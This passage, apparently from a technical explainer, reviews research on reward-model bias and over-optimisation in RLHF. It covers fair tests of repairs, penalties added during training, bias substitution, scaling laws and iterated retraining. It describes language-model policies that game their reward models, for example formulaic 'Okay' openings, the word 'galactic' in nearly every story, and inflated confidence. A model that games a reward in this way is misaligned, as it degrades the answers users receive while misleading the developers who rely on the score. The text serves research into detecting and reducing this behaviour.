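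Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that instructions matter. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives an overall preference, 42.8% of preferred answers contained bold type, compared with 16.8% of rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones contained bold type. The gap for lists was 6.6 percentage points in UltraFeedback and 11.8 in AlpacaEval. The researchers suggest that format has less influence when the judge scores specific qualities. But the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, and the judge in both was a language model, so the comparison doesn't establish that separate questions would help human raters.

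Instructions can also overcorrect. If the guidelines warn raters about padding, some may start rejecting every long answer, even when the length is justified. A pilot can catch this by having raters label the same counterfactual pairs under the old and new instructions, along with some pairs in which the longer answer contains information the user needs.

### A fair test of the repair

A drop in the targeted bias is weak evidence by itself, because almost any change to the data or further training could affect that bias. A fair test should include the following checks.

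- Make a random change of the same size. For removal or flipping, this means choosing the same number of comparisons at random. In the OLMo 2 experiment, random label swaps alone cut harmful compliance by 35%. For added comparisons, the matching control is to train on the same comparisons without the rewritten feature.
- Use new prompts and a different rewriter for the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting instructions for training and testing, so their reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.
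- Measure biases that the repair didn't target. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model that NCSOFT had repaired for length bias and other faults. Compared with the model it came from, it chose lists more often (84.0% against 68.5%). It also chose answers with an affirmative tone only 30.5% of the time, down from 59.5%, so a mild preference had become a strong aversion.
- Check accuracy on ordinary comparisons, and report it by subject as well as overall. If the benchmark's own labels favour the feature, a successful repair will look like a loss of accuracy, which is why Zhang and colleagues left out the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.
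- Compare the repaired model with people on the same pairs, and use enough of them. With 100 pairs before and 100 after, a change in a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 770 pairs each time, or fewer if the analysis takes account of using the same pairs twice. Train with several random seeds as well.

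## Whether the repaired reward model holds up under optimisation

A repaired reward model can choose well between existing answers and still fail once a policy trains against it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever new answers score highest. To test for this, developers train a policy against the repaired model and save copies of the policy during training. For each copy, they record the average reward-model score and a separate measure of quality, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. If the score keeps rising while quality falls, the policy is over-optimising against the reward model.

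The original reward model needs the same test for comparison, since a repair can help without preventing over-optimisation. Quality might still fall, but from a higher peak, later, or by less.

### Retraining on exploits that a policy found

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran this test in clinical counselling. Their policy read a conversation with a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The reward model was a proprietary Bradley–Terry model trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on annotations by clinical psychologists. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6.

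With the original reward model, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward-model score kept rising. The replies also became formulaic. The share that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

In a separate training run, a language model had listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to overvalue, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers used replies generated during training to build comparisons against these behaviours. Each comparison contained two replies to the same conversation. The chosen reply showed none of the behaviours and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one. The researchers added about 15,000 of these comparisons to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

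The repaired reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. When a policy was trained against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. This time, the language model flagged mostly different behaviours from those on the first list.

The new comparisons made up a third of the training data and addressed exploits that a policy had used, so the repair didn't fail because it was too small or badly targeted. But no person labelled the comparisons, and choosing replies that the original reward model scored highly may also have passed its other biases on to the new one. Baldo and colleagues tried a single round of retraining on one task, with one training run per condition.

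The change in exploits is harder to interpret. The language model writes its list from small samples of replies, so a second run against the original reward model might also have produced a different list. Counting the original 20 behaviours in the new policy's replies would test more directly whether the repair removed them.

### Penalising exploits during training

Baldo and colleagues see the result as support for a rival remedy, Dynalize, which leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It can propose one new penalty for a bad habit that high-scoring answers share. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

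$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system drops a penalty when none of the answers it checks in a step triggers it.

The researchers also tested Dynalize on short stories, using a public reward model and a writing benchmark scored out of 100. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

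| Task | Reward | Best quality | Quality at the end | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy trained with penalties was better at the end of training than the ordinary policy was at its peak, so the penalties helped more than stopping ordinary training early would have. Its quality still fell slightly after peaking, but part of that drop is expected because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements.

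One language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Two other language models rated the same conversations, and their ratings showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2, so the result doesn't depend on GLM 5.2 being the judge. About half of the gain came from one of the five criteria, whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates, which is close to what the penalties target. The other four criteria, including clinical accuracy, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

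Penalties can act only after a habit has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread under Dynalize too, until a penalty targeted them. The language model also has to identify a habit as bad, so it may miss a persuasive falsehood that it classifies as true. But the two remedies can be combined, and the retrained reward model again gave better results with penalties than alone.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

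A repair can remove the bias it targets and make another one worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
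| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

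Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, but the length penalty may explain some of the change more simply. Hedges take up words, so the penalty directly rewards the policy for leaving them out, and a shorter answer gives the model less room to work out a fact. The researchers also set the size of the penalty by hand, without estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so it may have been too strong. On any of these explanations, a developer who checked only length would have judged the repair a success.

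How a repair affects other features depends partly on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation of length and one per standard deviation of confidence. Suppose also that both features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, with correlation $\rho$. At a tilt strength of 1, the ideal policy raises average confidence by $1+\rho$ standard deviations. After a repair removes the reward for length, the increase is 1 standard deviation.

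If longer answers tend to hedge more, so that $\rho=-0.5$, the repair doubles the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1, because the reward for length had been limiting the rise. If $\rho=0$, the repair leaves the rise unchanged. The repaired reward model is the same in both cases, so it would get the same results on any fixed set of test answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result by keeping the reward model, the repair and the test data the same and changing only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the repair can succeed, strengthen another bias, or overcorrect and lower quality. No score computed from the fixed test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the data include the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Developers can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the policies trained before and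 after the repair, provided that they also measure the other features that might change.

A survey of 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that a policy improved but didn't measure a full set of other features, and five had settings in which quality fell.

The researchers didn't retrain a reward model on length-balanced comparisons. The closest method they tested, from Huang and colleagues, adjusts finished scores to remove their correlation with length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general prompts.

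However, best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models now tended to score longer answers lower. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. On school mathematics, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. Balancing comparisons could fail similarly if long answers win too often on one subject and too rarely on another while the total looks even.

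### Over-optimisation with correct labels

Policies can exploit a reward model even when every label is right. The classic evidence is an OpenAI experiment on GPT-3 models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They then trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model.

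The labels contained no noise, because the answer that the gold model scored higher won every comparison. There was therefore no carelessness, disagreement or bias relative to the gold model, which the researchers also used to judge the policy. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but that gave noisier results.

The gold score still rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with PPO and with best-of-N. For best-of-N, it followed

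$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. (Here $\beta$ is not the weight of the drift penalty.) Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

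A drift penalty didn't solve the problem. In these experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, but above that every model improved with more data. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same ones four times gave no improvement.

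Even correct labels don't record how much better the winning answer was. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. With human raters, that mismatch would add to the over-optimisation seen here.

### Why optimisation outruns the comparisons

Random error in the scores doesn't by itself explain why quality falls. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse in the direction that optimisation pushes.

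Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy moves towards answers that nobody has compared, as in the earlier example of an answer ten times the usual length. Even if every label is correct, the labels may not show where extra length stops helping.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. With $M$ comparisons, raters have seen at most $2M$ answers, and no policy can do better on average than choosing the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, which leads to the limit

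$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, only more comparisons, not more optimisation, can raise the limit. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because a real reward model can also learn about answers similar to those it has seen.

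The researchers tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that optimisation reached grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the curve continued, achieving the same gain again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and implies 150 million.

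The dataset versions ranged from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment measures the value of covering more prompts, not of collecting more labels on the same ones. The same trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. That noise mostly affected close comparisons and favoured no particular feature, so it resembles carelessness more than a shared bias.

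Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. Their curves show the best quality reached, not how far quality fell afterwards, so they support the importance of coverage but don't fully replicate the earlier decline.

### The case for repeated collection

Despite these results, repairing the data may still work if developers do it repeatedly. They can train a policy, have people compare answers of the kind the reward model gets wrong because nobody has compared them, retrain the reward model and start again. A single repair can't address exploits that appear only after it, so the new exploits that Baldo and colleagues found are to be expected after the first round of a process that needs several. Their first round also didn't use fresh human labels.

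Gao and colleagues predicted how much retraining the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning would help. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds and retrain each time, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d\log k$, assuming every round behaves like the first. By this formula, going from three rounds to four adds only 42% as much as going from one to two.

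In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They collected new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence when the policy restarted each round from the supervised model, however they combined the data.

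Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But a reward model trained on only the newest comparisons, about as many as in the first round, also avoided the collapse. This suggests that it matters which policy wrote the answers, not just how many comparisons there are.

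The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in every setup the researchers tried. The first round may also have been unusually easy to improve on because it used only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 for their reward models to do much better than chance.

Restarting the policy mattered too. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a newly trained reward model. Repairing a reward model may therefore not undo the behaviour a policy learned from the old one.

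Other work suggests that repeated repairs can need relatively few labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, a reward for average speed could teach cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. In each round, the method collects preferences between the current policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, then learns a correction to add to the original reward. The method is designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences. Where they conflict, the method favours lowering the reward for the bad behaviour over raising it for the good behaviour.

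On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the repair method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences. But these were control tasks with simulated labels. A language model can produce a far wider range of outputs, so a few corrections may cover much less of what it could exploit.

Simulated labels also favour repeated collection, because the simulated rater judges each new policy's answers by the same standard that defines quality. Human raters may become less accurate as the policy changes. The readers studied by Wen and colleagues, for example, did worse than chance when judging a trained model's arguments.

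### Telling the explanations apart

The repairs may have failed because they were too small and too few, or because any affordable set of comparisons leaves errors for a policy to exploit. Developers could find out which by extending the counselling experiment to several rounds. In each round, they would add the same number of new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, restart the policy, and train it to the same KL divergence.

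| Measurement | If repairs have been too few or too small | If exploitable errors always remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in quality after its peak | Shrinks to nothing over successive rounds | Levels off above zero |
| Harm from exploits that appear in each round | Declines | Stays about the same |
| Quality under stronger optimisation after the last round | Holds up | Falls again |

Existing results partly fit both columns. In the four-round simulation, the drop in quality shrank a great deal but didn't disappear. The answer may also depend on how strongly developers optimise, since repeated repairs could be enough for a policy that stays close to its starting point but not for one that moves far from it.

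The experiment would need a control group that gets the same number of extra comparisons, but of the starting policy's answers. If these work as well as comparisons of the latest policy's answers, the benefit comes from the amount of data rather than better coverage.

Raters should label some questions with known answers, to check their accuracy. If quality falls even though they label the latest answers correctly, the reward model needs wider coverage, a better fit or weaker optimisation against it.
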